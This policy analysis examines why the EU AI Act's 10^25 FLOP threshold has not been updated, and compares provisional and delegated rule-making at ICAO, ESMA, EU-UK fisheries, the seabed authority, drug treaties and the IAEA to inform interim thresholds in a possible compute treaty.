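Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported on 30 July that the Commission would use a meeting on 18 September to brief member states on its plan to update the 10^25 threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies. Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and wanted a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. Article 52 already contains a form of rebuttal, so they presumably wanted one that providers could use more easily.

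Governments that wanted lighter rules and scientists worried about AI risk were therefore both asking for a new number. This unusual agreement ought to have made the update easy, but they did not necessarily agree on the details. A government protecting a national company wants that company to fall below the threshold, while a safety researcher wants regulators to focus on the most dangerous models.

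In February 2026 the Commission's list of work for the year included an update to the threshold. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document that put rules for enforcement first and set aside several other measures, including the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported that a delegated act on the compute threshold was "tentatively scheduled for 2026". The Commission expected to leave some measures for later, including rules on paying the Scientific Panel's members.

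By April the plan to update the threshold looked less firm. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, did not change Article 51. It postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems but not those on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Enforcement of the general-purpose duties therefore began in August with the 2023 threshold still in place.

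Criticism continued into the autumn. According to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel expected hundreds of models to pass 10^25 in the next few years and said nobody knew how the Commission would supervise them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, defended the Act in October. According to Arab48, she said its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and the Commission was drawing on the panel's recommendations.

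The official online text still set the threshold at 10^25 in late November 2026, and no draft delegated act seems to have become public since. If the Commission adopted one in December, it would not take effect before March 2027 unless the Parliament and Council both waived their right to object.

### Why the number has not moved

Delegating the power may not by itself produce timely updates. In November 2026, sixteen months after the reported plan, the text was still unchanged. The objection period explains none of this delay, because it starts only when the Commission adopts an act, and an urgency procedure would not have helped either. The entire delay occurred while the Commission was deciding whether to act.

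Article 51(3) makes it easy for the Commission to delay changing the threshold. The Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, but only "when necessary", and it is the first to decide whether a change is necessary. The article sets no review date. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that where a law doesn't specify timing, the Commission can choose when to adopt such measures. A member state could in principle sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would have to prove that a change had become necessary. That is hard because the threshold is meant to identify systemic risk, which is a vague term.

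A legal deadline would not ensure that the Commission updates the threshold on time. The EU's 2012 law on biocides required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 setting criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. It adopted the criteria in 2017, nearly four years late. If progress is sixfold per year, a compute threshold updated four years late would be wrong by a factor of about 1,300.

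The threshold may also have stayed unchanged for innocent reasons, which weakens the conclusion. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so an outdated number did limited harm. It may also have thought that 10^25 was still good enough. If the main worry is efficient models that reach high capability with little computation, as the previous section's estimates suggest it should be, then raising the number would make the problem worse. In that case the Commission would have been right to resist, even with France, Germany and Bengio on the other side. On Epoch AI's projections, a threshold of 10^26 would also have soon become outdated, and the Commission would have faced the same request again.

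The Commission does not seem to have published its reasons for waiting, but it has shown how it thinks about timing. In 2025 it preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plan to simplify digital rules, according to Bertuzzi's July report. This had a practical advantage, because the Parliament and Council could have bargained over a number inside the simplification package along with everything else. In June 2026 the Commission objected to a fixed deadline for a different set of delegated acts under the AI Act. It warned, in a statement in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), that a deadline could turn a continuing power into "a one-time exercise". It wanted to act whenever a concrete problem arose. This is a reasonable way to use a delegated power, but it depends on the Commission acting when a problem does arise.

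Predictability is another likely reason. In an April article, Bertuzzi presents the threshold as a test of how adaptable rules fit with legal certainty, and companies plan training runs months ahead. Other rules also depend on the number. In draft guidelines from 2025, the AI Office proposed to treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification uses more than a third of the threshold compute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would also raise that cutoff from about 3.3×10^24 to 3.3×10^25 FLOP. By the autumn, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, so a higher threshold might have freed some of them from the strictest duties in the middle of its first round of checks.

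Staffing, however, gives the Commission an obvious reason to raise the threshold. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Under GovAI's upper forecast for the end of 2028, a unit of that size would have eight or nine models above 10^25 for each member of staff. The Commission still has not proposed a higher threshold, which suggests either that it had strong reasons to wait or that nobody senior made it a priority. The public record does not settle which.

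The EU is only one case, and a threshold that triggers paperwork may get less attention than one that triggers a ban. But proposals for interim values tend to merge two problems that this case separates, which are delay before a decision and delay between the decision and its legal effect. An interim power shortens only the second. In the EU, the delay that mattered came before any decision. A treaty's technical body could also lose months at that stage if its members disagreed about whether to raise or lower the threshold, or if the treaty let them choose when to review it.

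## How the International Civil Aviation Organization sets binding technical standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, routinely amends technical rules for 193 states, whereas the European Commission has not changed its one threshold in more than two years. At a single session in early 2024, ICAO's Council approved changes to 15 of the 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded the organisation, according to ICAO. None of these changes needed ratification. The convention is probably the largest working example of a treaty whose technical rules can change without a new treaty. It is a weaker precedent for giving power to experts, because ICAO's Council consists of governments.

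ICAO's organs resemble those a compute treaty would probably have. The Assembly of all member states, which normally meets every three years, corresponds to the conference of the parties, and the Council corresponds to the executive council. The Assembly elects states to the Council for three-year terms. The Council had 36 members until this November and now has 40. Council members keep permanent representatives in Montréal, so the Council can act between Assemblies. The main technical body is the Air Navigation Commission, made up of aviation specialists whom governments nominate and the Council appoints. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, this body considers and recommends standards, and the Council adopts them.

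The annexes contain standards, which bind a state unless it gives notice that its own rules differ, and recommended practices, which are only advice. ICAO counts over 12,000 standards and recommended practices in total. The Council can also turn a recommended practice into a standard. For example, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022) lists a recommendation that was due to become a standard, which called for small aircraft carrying six to nine passengers to have systems that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

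### One standard from proposal to application

Most proposals begin in a panel, a group of specialists from governments and international organisations. The Air Navigation Commission reviews a panel's draft twice, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a guide by the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA. Between the reviews, ICAO sends the draft to governments and international organisations for comment in a document called a State Letter. The recommendation sent to the Council includes an impact assessment and an implementation plan, according to *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, an article in ICAO's magazine, Uniting Aviation.

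A different expert group, the Council's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection, handles aircraft noise and emissions. It met in Montréal from 17 to 28 February 2025 and made 31 recommendations, including stricter limits on noise and carbon dioxide, according to ICAO's *International community achieves progress towards sustainable aviation, net zero carbon emissions* (2025). ICAO consulted member states, and the Council adopted the new standards on 27 March 2026, thirteen months after the meeting. The standards tighten the carbon dioxide limit for new aircraft designs by 10%, and the noise limit by six decibels for large types and two for smaller ones, according to ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards*.

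Adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the Council, which meant 24 states in March and means 27 now. The adopted text is not yet binding. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, the Council submits it to all member states, and it takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of states register their disapproval. In practice the Council allows four months from the end of its session, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For the noise and emissions standards, it chose 3 August 2026. To block them, 97 governments would have had to object by then, and any government that did nothing in effect accepted them. Opponents have a far harder time blocking a measure under this non-objection procedure than under those of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the EU.

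Each ICAO member can, however, decline a standard for itself. Article 38 requires a state that finds a standard impracticable, or prefers a different rule, to tell ICAO how its practice differs. ICAO then informs the other states, which do not have to approve. The Convention allows states sixty days from the adoption of an amendment to give this notice. For the 2026 standards, that period ended in late May, about ten weeks before they took effect. In practice, ICAO allows more time, setting the deadline one month before a standard applies, which in this case was 1 December.

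The standards apply from 1 January 2027, but manufacturers have longer to meet the new limits. New designs must meet the noise limit from 2029 and the carbon dioxide limit from 2031. From 2035, a separate carbon dioxide limit covers new deliveries of types already in production. Supersonic jets must meet today's subsonic noise limits from 2029. Long notice does little harm in aviation because aircraft take many years to design, but it would do much more harm to a compute treaty.

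A standard typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption, according to ICAO's *How long does it take for States to develop and agree*, though ICAO can sometimes move faster. Over two years, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 9 if it fell threefold a year, or 36 if it fell sixfold. The four-month objection period is a small part of the time ICAO takes. As in the EU, most of the time passes before the decision, but ICAO spends it on drafting and consultation, usually followed by a vote.

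### Why no majority has ever objected

ICAO says that in over 70 years, disapproval by more than half of its members has never stopped an amendment. Governments may have agreed with the standards or settled their differences beforehand, or many may not have been paying attention, so this record doesn't prove that states will accept binding technical changes if they have a right to object.

Governments surely accept ICAO standards partly because they agree with them. An airline that flies to forty countries needs roughly the same rules in each, so many governments probably care more about having a common rule than about its exact wording.

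The evidence is strongest for earlier bargaining. In January 2022, the European Commission proposed a common EU position on ten amendments before the ICAO Council had voted on any of them. The position covered both the Council vote, where seven EU countries then had seats, and the reply that all EU members would give to ICAO afterwards. The same document shows how objections are handled during drafting. Participants in a panel meeting revised several proposed health rules until they reached consensus. The EU's aviation safety agency also supplied data for ICAO's cost-benefit analysis of the ground warning systems. That analysis found that the benefits justified fitting them to new aircraft but not to existing ones.

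By the time of the vote, it is usually too late to change much. The airline pilots' association IFALPA, in *InterPilot* (2016), calls its chance to influence a draft at the Air Navigation Commission's final review "very limited". The carbon dioxide limits for types already in production also look like the product of bargaining, presumably among governments and manufacturers before the limits were drafted. Aircraft under 46 tonnes keep a limit that the environmental committee had set at an earlier meeting, while those above 150 tonnes must beat the old limit for new designs by 2%.

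Inattention is harder to measure, because governments stay silent both when they approve a change and when they haven't read it. The volume of changes makes inattention plausible. After the 2024 session, a small aviation ministry would have had about four months to study changes to 15 annexes. Even an attentive government would need 96 others to join it in blocking a change, and nobody has the job of organising them.

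The right to notify a difference probably matters as much as any of this. A government that dislikes a standard can write one letter and keep its own rule, so it has little reason to spend months collecting objections. The record therefore doesn't show that 193 states would accept a threshold they could not opt out of. If the drafters of a compute treaty copied the majority-objection rule but removed the opt-out, governments that disliked a threshold would have to fight it in the Council or organise a majority against it. ICAO's seventy quiet years with an opt-out would not predict how often they would do so.

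### Changing the Convention itself

ICAO is much slower to change the treaty than to change an annex. An amendment to the Convention needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then ratification by a number of states that the Assembly chooses, which must be at least two-thirds of the membership. On 6 October 2016, at an Assembly in Montréal, states signed two protocols, one enlarging the Council from 36 seats to 40 and the other enlarging the Air Navigation Commission from 19 members to 21. ICAO had 191 members at the time, and each protocol needed 128 ratifications. According to ICAO, Ecuador deposited the 128th ratification of both protocols on 12 June 2026, and they took effect immediately.

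That was nine years and eight months after the signing. ICAO then had to hold an extraordinary Assembly to fill the new Council seats. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* reported that the Assembly elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia on 20 November 2026.

Parliaments often put off ratification because they have more urgent business, and few voters ask about the size of ICAO's Council. The delay does not seem to have come from strong opposition to the four extra seats. A compute threshold would get more attention, but also more resistance. If ratifying a new threshold took as long, the computation needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of about 40,000 even at the slow, threefold rate. A threshold written into a treaty could not stay useful through such a change unless somebody could revise it without ratification.

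### The 2016 ban on battery cargo

The Council has twice adopted provisional measures that resemble an interim value. On 22 February 2016 it banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft "on an interim basis" (ICAO, 2016). The batteries can overheat and catch fire, and fires in a cargo hold are hard to put out. The ban took effect on 1 April, 39 days later, and was to last until ICAO had a performance standard for battery packaging, which it expected by 2018.

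The ban was total for the cargo it covered, but it did not apply to batteries inside passengers' phones and laptops or to batteries packed with equipment. Covered shipments could still travel on cargo aircraft in packages labeled "Cargo Aircraft Only", as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond explained in *ICAO Bans Bulk Shipments of Lithium Batteries as Cargo on Passenger Aircraft*. The Air Navigation Commission and three expert panels, on dangerous goods, flight operations and airworthiness, had reviewed the question first, so the 39 days do not include their review.

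The Council could act so quickly partly because it did not have to amend an annex. The annex on dangerous goods requires states to follow a separate manual, the Technical Instructions, which the Council can change without waiting for the objection period in Article 90. States accepted this arrangement when they accepted the annex. A compute treaty could similarly contain the ban and refer to a separate document for the threshold.

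Two influential groups, the aircraft manufacturers' and pilots' associations, had pressed for the measure. Its costs fell mainly on battery shippers and the airlines that carried their cargo. The costs of a lower compute threshold would fall on a handful of AI companies, each with strong reasons to oppose it.

The ban also had no expiry date. Its end depended on a packaging standard, but the expected year passed without a general return to passenger aircraft, and air cargo rules still barred these shipments in 2025. That may be the right result if safe packaging is hard to design, but it shows that a provisional measure can last indefinitely if it ends only when other work is finished. An interim compute threshold set to last "until the body completes its review" would carry the same risk.

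### The 2020 change of the carbon baseline

The closer case concerns a single number. Under the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which the Assembly agreed in 2016, airlines pay for emission reductions elsewhere when international aviation emits more carbon dioxide than a baseline. States could volunteer for a pilot phase from 2021 to 2023. In that phase, the basic formula for what an airline had to offset in a year was:

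offset = E × (T − B) / T

E is the airline's emissions on the routes covered, T is the total emissions on those routes, and B is the baseline. If T is below B, the airline owes nothing. The Assembly had set B at the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions, expecting two ordinary years.

The pandemic then grounded much of the world's fleet. ICAO forecast that international capacity in 2020 would fall by up to 63%. The original formula would have produced a much lower baseline, so airlines would have had to offset far more while flying less. On 30 June 2020 the Council decided to use the 2019 figure in place of the 2020 figure for the pilot phase (ICAO, 2020). The airline association IATA (2020) put 2019 emissions at 580 million tonnes.

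In a hypothetical case where 2020 emissions fell by 60%, to 232 million tonnes, the average of the two years would have been 406 million. If total emissions then recovered to 500 million, an airline that emitted 10 million tonnes would have had to offset about 1.9 million using that average, but nothing under the Council's decision.

The Council's power to act came from a paragraph of the Assembly's resolution on the scheme, which called for safeguards against "inappropriate economic burden" and asked the Council to decide when and how to use them. The Council therefore judged both whether the burden was inappropriate and how to respond. In ICAO's *Draft* (2020) of the decision, from the day before, the change looks like an interim value because it covered only the pilot phase and any extension would go to the next Assembly "for decision". As with the batteries, the Council did not amend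 an annex. It was to publish the 2019 values in documents that the annex on environmental protection refers to.

The airline industry welcomed the change, but environmental groups objected. The Environmental Defense Fund called it a "bad precedent" for other carbon markets, according to Halldale's *ICAO Drops 2020 Emissions from CORSIA Baseline*. Shortly before the decision, a campaigner quoted in Agence Europe's *CORSIA EU takes a position in favour of 2019 as baseline period* predicted that airlines would probably have no offsetting duty until 2023 or even 2025. The prediction was right about the pilot phase, when emissions stayed below the 2019 level throughout and airlines had nothing to offset.

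The Assembly took up the baseline again in autumn 2022. According to an ICAO working paper with the proposed text, the revision would "confirm" the Council's decision for the pilot phase. ICAO's *Resolution A41-22* did so, and set the baseline for 2024 to 2035 at 85% of 2019 emissions. The industry had resisted the lower baseline because of its cost, according to GreenAir News. In the invented example, 85% of 2019 emissions is 493 million tonnes, and the same airline would have to offset about 0.14 million tonnes. The Assembly's baseline was stricter than the Council's, but probably much looser than the original formula would have produced.

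The Council's number had already applied for 21 months when the Assembly confirmed it. Reversing it would have meant charging airlines for two years in which they had been told they owed nothing. The Assembly could change the number for later years, and did, but it had little practical freedom to change it for the period already past. The original formula never came back, although a return was always unlikely after a year as unusual as 2020.

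The provisional number settled the baseline for the pilot phase, but the political dispute over the scheme continued. At the 2025 Assembly, China proposed revising the 2022 baseline through later reviews, and Pakistan raised its cost to developing countries, according to ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 17* (2025).

| | Decision | Effect | Built-in end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and emissions standards | 27 March 2026 | 3 August 2026 | None |
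| Battery cargo ban | 22 February 2016 | 1 April 2016 | When ICAO has a packaging standard |
| Carbon baseline | 30 June 2020 | 1 January 2021, when the pilot phase began | End of 2023 |
| Larger Council | 6 October 2016 | 12 June 2026 | None |

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Council, a political body of 36 governments, made the decision in both provisional cases. Experts reviewed the battery question and analysed the effects of the pandemic, but they could not make binding decisions. The two cases are evidence that states will let a smaller group of states act for them between meetings of the full membership. They are much weaker evidence that states would give the same power to a director-general or a committee of scientists.

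Instead of letting experts set interim thresholds, a treaty could give that power to a standing executive council. The council could adopt a new threshold within weeks of receiving a technical finding, as quickly as the ICAO Council acted on batteries, and the finding would have political backing from the start. However, the states with the largest AI companies would almost certainly sit on such a council. ICAO's Convention gives priority in its Council elections to states of chief importance in air transport, and an AI treaty would very likely have a similar rule. Industry can also influence ICAO's committees through their experts, but on an executive council a company's home government would have a vote.

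Technical experts have an easier task in aviation than in AI. ICAO can set a noise limit by measuring aircraft that already fly, and investigators can usually find out why an aircraft crashed. Nobody can measure as directly how much computation makes a model dangerous, so members of an AI council would have more room to dispute a finding they disliked.

A more serious difference is that states can opt out. Only 88 states had volunteered for the first year of the carbon scheme, so the 2020 baseline applied to offsetting on routes between those states. Under Article 38, any state can depart from an ordinary standard by notifying ICAO of the difference. This does little harm when a small country keeps its own rule on pilot licences, but a compute ban would fail where it mattered most if a country with a leading AI company opted out.

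Opting out of an aviation standard can also restrict a country's airlines. Under Article 33 of the Convention, states must recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crew only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a government goes below those standards, other countries may close their airports to its airlines. AI companies don't need this kind of physical access to other countries to operate their models. A treaty could try to create a similar deterrent by denying chips or market access to states that opted out, but the other parties would have to be willing to enforce it against a powerful state.

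The Chicago Convention allows no opt-out in one area, the high seas, where Article 12 applies ICAO's own rules of the air. States accepted this for airspace that belongs to none of them, where aircraft following different rules might collide. Training runs, by contrast, take place on a state's own territory, where governments guard their authority much more closely.

Countries may also have weaker incentives to cooperate on frontier AI than on aviation safety. When one airline's aircraft becomes safer, passengers and competing airlines benefit. A country that keeps training larger models while others stop may gain a military or commercial lead, and its government might value that lead more than the treaty. Much of the industry also supported both of ICAO's provisional measures. The Council has never quickly imposed a provisional limit on the main business of a leading member's largest companies,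 as a lower compute threshold could.

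## Where provisional numbers and controls already bind

A council of governments made both of ICAO's provisional decisions. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's body of financial regulators, offers a closer precedent for a technical body setting an interim value. In March 2020 it halved a legal reporting threshold on its own authority, with immediate effect and for three months. It renewed the lower threshold three times and then let it lapse. Ten months later the lower threshold became permanent law.

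### The short-selling threshold of March 2020

A short seller typically borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Regulators want to know about large short positions because these can push a falling market down further. Under the EU's Short Selling Regulation of 2012, an investor had to notify the national regulator once its net short position (its bets on a fall minus its holdings) reached 0.2% of a company's share capital, or €20 million for a company whose shares were worth €10 billion. It had to notify the regulator again at every further 0.1%, and at 0.5% it also had to disclose the position publicly.

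Article 28 of the regulation, as ESMA reproduces it, lets the authority act alone in exceptional circumstances. There must be a cross-border threat to orderly markets or financial stability that national regulators have failed to deal with adequately. ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It must also give national regulators 24 hours' notice, or less if that is impossible, and publish its reasons and evidence. The measure can bind as soon as it is published. It expires after three months unless ESMA renews it under the same conditions. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' ministers vote on the measure or its renewal.

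By 16 March 2020, EU stock markets had lost 30% in under four weeks, and Spain and Italy had each banned short sales of dozens of shares for one day. In its decision of 16 March, ESMA (2020) lowered the first notification threshold to 0.1%, so the fund in the example would have to report at €10 million. The same article would have allowed ESMA to ban short selling altogether. ESMA chose the milder step because regulators needed to see the smaller positions to judge whether stronger measures were necessary.

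ESMA conceded that markets had so far "functioned orderly". Its case for an emergency therefore rested on a forecast that prices might spiral and that short positions too small to report might feed the spiral. A technical body that learned of a sudden jump in training efficiency would be in much the same position, with good reason to expect a dangerous model but unable to identify one yet. ESMA also wrote that it would return to the 0.2% reporting threshold "as soon as the situation improves".

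The situation had partly improved by June, when the main euro-area share index was 13% below its February level instead of 30%. ESMA (2020) renewed the measure anyway, arguing that markets were still fragile and that the national short-selling bans that had replaced the one-day bans had just ended. It also cited the newly visible net short positions between 0.1% and 0.2%. About 7% of shares had one on 16 March, and the average from then until 1 June was about 11%.

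ESMA also argued that firms had already adapted their reporting systems, so a renewal would add nothing to their costs. This was probably true, but it would be true of almost any provisional number after three months, good or bad. ESMA again promised to return to 0.2% when things improved.

It renewed the lower threshold in September and December, then let it expire. In *Temporary lowering of notification threshold expires* (2021), the Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen told investors that from 20 March 2021 they again had to report only at 0.2%. The old threshold returned without a vote, as the expiry rule's drafters had intended.

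### How the temporary number became permanent

The Short Selling Regulation also has a slower route for lasting changes. ESMA can send the European Commission an opinion that the threshold no longer fits the market, and the Commission can then amend it by delegated act, as it would to change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. On its own, ESMA can adopt only emergency measures.

ESMA took the slower route within two months of the lapse. Its *Opinion for the adjustment of the threshold set out in Article 5(2)* (2021) drew its strongest argument from the provisional year. Positions between 0.1% and 0.2% had made up about 40% of all net short positions from March to June 2020, and between 23% and 33% of their market value. At 0.1%, fewer than 500 additional investors would have to report. ESMA had reviewed the threshold in 2013 and 2017 and kept it at 0.2% both times, but it could not compare 0.2%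 with a lower number because nobody had tried one. An interim value can provide evidence of what a different number would catch, even if the emergency behind it passes.

However, the evidence was rather one-sided. ESMA showed how much more regulators could see, but gave no example of harm the extra data had helped prevent. It also skipped a public consultation and full cost-benefit analysis because the matter was urgent, although it accepted in the same opinion that market conditions no longer justified emergency measures.

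ESMA's better reason for wanting a permanent change was that an emergency threshold produces data only from the day it starts, so regulators cannot see how positions built up beforehand. A compute treaty would have the same problem if a lower reporting threshold applied only after a jump, because the technical body would know little about the smaller runs that led to it.

The European Commission agreed with ESMA on 27 September 2021. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/27* (2021) gives as one reason that costs should be negligible, since firms had been applying 0.1% for months. The Parliament and Council did not object, and their time to do so ended on 27 December, according to Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. The new threshold applied from 31 January 2022, as set out in ESMA's *How to report the NSPs under the new reporting threshold of 0.1%* (2022).

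The old number was therefore back in force for 317 days. About 60% of that time passed before the Commission acted on ESMA's opinion, and most of the rest was the objection period. The gap seems to have mattered little for share reporting. But if a compute threshold lapsed for 317 days while algorithmic progress cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 6 a year, that computation would fall by a factor of almost 5 before the threshold was restored.

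ESMA's measure closely resembles an interim compute threshold. An expert body changed one number in a binding law, the change applied at once for a limited time, and a political institution later decided what to do. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld ESMA's Article 28 powers in 2014, after a British challenge. But the differences all make ESMA's task easier. The threshold triggered a confidential report to a regulator, so a mistake meant some extra paperwork. ESMA's voting board consists of the heads of the national regulators, who know their own markets and have to apply the result. And ESMA itself decided on each renewal, whereas the conference of the parties would decide what happened to an interim compute threshold.

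### Britain's change of mind

Britain started with the same provisional threshold but ended up with a different permanent one. ESMA's decisions stopped applying there when the post-Brexit transition ended at the end of 2020, and the threshold went back to 0.2%. The finance ministry restored 0.1% from 1 February 2021 with no end date. It held no public consultation, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, spoke to some of the affected firms. The ministry expected little effect because most firms had been reporting at 0.1% since March 2020, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Short Selling (Notification Thresholds) Regulations 2021* (2021).

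In December 2022 the UK government asked for views as part of reforms meant to make the financial sector more competitive. Firms replied that the lower threshold of 0.1% had greatly increased how many reports they had to file. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Short Selling (Notification Threshold) Regulations 2023* (2023) calls the result "disproportionately burdensome", and the threshold returned to 0.2% in February 2024. The government had considered keeping 0.1% and making each report easier to file, but that would not have reduced the number of reports much. According to the FCA, new British rules took effect on 13 July 2026 and keep the 0.2% threshold (HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes new rules on short selling*).

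The costs were small, under £5 million a year by the Treasury's own estimate, so the two outcomes may reflect politics more than which number was right. Still, both governments confirmed the provisional value without a public consultation, and the one that later consulted the public changed its mind. If a conference of the parties reviewed an interim threshold using only the technical body's evidence, it could easily make the threshold permanent in the same way.

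### Catch limits when talks fail

Provisional fishing limits can become binding without anyone declaring an emergency. Each year, the EU and Britain negotiate a total allowable catch for each of the many fish stocks they share. Under their Trade and Cooperation Agreement, they should finish by 10 December and must keep negotiating if they have not. Senedd Research's *Trade & Cooperation Agreement*, a briefing for the Welsh parliament, explains that if a stock still has no agreed limit on 20 December, provisional arrangements apply from 1 January. Article 499 of the agreement requires each side to set a provisional limit at the level advised by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body. That limit lasts until the two sides agree on another.

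The scientists publish advice each year anyway, and whether it binds depends on the date, so they never have to decide to use a power. This avoids the delay that has held up the European Commission's compute threshold, which can change only after somebody concludes that a change is necessary. It also makes the advice harder to attack as a use of political authority, though governments might take more interest in who wrote it if they expected it to bind.

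The default has rarely been needed so far. The two sides signed the agreement only on 30 December 2020. The EU had already set temporary limits on 17 December, according to Agence Europe's *European fishing industry dismayed at post-Brexit arrangements*, and the negotiators did not settle the 2021 limits until June. For 2022 they narrowly missed the default date of 20 December but agreed before the new year. They reached agreement for 2023 on 16 December 2022, four days before the default date (Council of the EU), and for 2024 on 6 December 2023 (European Commission). They also agreed limits for 2025 and 2026.

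The two sides would have strong reasons to agree even without the default, because fleets need to know their quotas in January and a dispute could spread to other trade. The default may also help, since each government knows what will happen if it holds out.

Article 499 also excludes "special stocks", for which the scientific number is hardest to accept. These include any stock for which ICES advises no catch at all, and vulnerable stocks in mixed fisheries, where boats catch several species together. A joint committee of the two sides was to write separate guidelines for them. They are excluded because EU boats must generally land everything they catch, so a boat with no quota left for one species may have to stop fishing for all the others. The Council of the EU's quota regulation for 2025 cites this "choke species" problem as grounds for setting some limits above the scientific advice.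 The UK government's *Change of circumstances in fishing opportunities for British fishing boats* (2025) records that Britain received an allocation of Celtic Sea whiting for 2026 even though ICES had advised a zero catch.

New science during the year doesn't automatically change the limits either. In the written record of limits for 2025, the two delegations promised only to discuss any new ICES advice and consider whether to change the limits (UK government).

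Under the same rule, a compute treaty would apply the scientific committee's recommended threshold from 1 January if the conference had not agreed on one by a fixed date. This would handle gradual drift well but do nothing about a new training method that appeared in February. The drafters would also face pressure to list "special" cases, and the largest developers' training runs would be the obvious candidates.

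### Provisional rules for the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its expert Legal and Technical Commission drafts the rules, its Council of 36 member states adopts them, and its Assembly of all members approves them. Article 162 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets the Council "adopt and apply provisionally" rules on prospecting, exploration and mining before the Assembly approves them. These rules remain in force provisionally until the Assembly approves them or the Council amends them in light of the Assembly's views.

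The rules have no expiry date, and the Assembly cannot cancel them on its own. If it disagrees with them, it must send the matter back to the Council under a 1994 agreement that revised the mining provisions. A provisional rule could therefore stay in force for years against the wishes of most members. The Council's power seems stronger than ESMA's, which expires every three months.

In practice the provisional stage has been very short, because the Council and the Assembly usually meet at around the same time of year in Kingston, Jamaica. In July 2013 the Council doubled the fee for applying to explore for polymetallic nodules, lumps of metal ore on the seabed, from $250,000 to $500,000. The Assembly approved the change the same week. It was just as quick to approve the original exploration rules for nodules in 2000 and the rules for two other kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012.

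Before such rules can apply provisionally, the Council must adopt them by consensus, which the Convention defines as the absence of any formal objection. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause requiring the Council to complete rules for commercial mining within two years. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline and was still negotiating two years later, so it had no commercial mining rules to apply provisionally. A compute treaty whose executive council needed consensus to set an interim value would have the same weakness, because one member with a large AI company could block the value.

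### Provisional control of drugs

The drug treaties are a closer parallel to a ban on training runs because they restrict what people may make and sell. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a government or the World Health Organization (WHO) can notify the UN that a substance may need international control. WHO's experts then assess whether it is liable to abuse and harmful in the same way as drugs already listed. This takes time, so Article 3 allows the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 member states, to act before WHO has finished. It may require all parties to apply Schedule I, the convention's standard set of strict controls, until there is a final decision.

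Governments impose the provisional control before the experts make their finding, the reverse of the order for an interim compute threshold. But the experts strongly constrain the permanent decision, because the commission can add a substance only in accordance with WHO's recommendation. The commission can reject that recommendation but can't substitute its own.

The treaty also fixes in advance how strict the provisional control is, and the commission decides only whether to apply it. The control has no expiry date, so a slow assessment by WHO would prolong it. A party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a decision that changes the schedules, and the decision stays in force during the review. A provisional control does not change the schedules, so the treaty's wording seems to exclude it from this review.

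The commission appears to have used the provisional power rarely, if ever. One likely reason is that governments worried about a new drug can control it at home without waiting for the commission. Under Article 2 of the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamines, each party need only examine the possibility of provisional control and can decide for itself whether to impose it. The convention doesn't require any party to control the drug until 180 days after the commission's final decision.

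In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration, acting alone under an emergency power in the Controlled Substances Act, put a whole class of fentanyl-related substances under the strictest domestic controls for two years. Congress extended the order repeatedly from 2020 onwards and made the control permanent in July 2025. Congress had to revisit the control each time it was due to expire, but never let it lapse, probably because few members wanted to be responsible for loosening controls on fentanyl.

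### A number that experts have left alone

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its agreements with states oblige it to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" but do not define the term. In the 1970s, on the advice of an expert group, the IAEA settled on 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Each figure is meant to be roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. No conference had to ratify the figures, and the IAEA could in principle lower them without changing a treaty.

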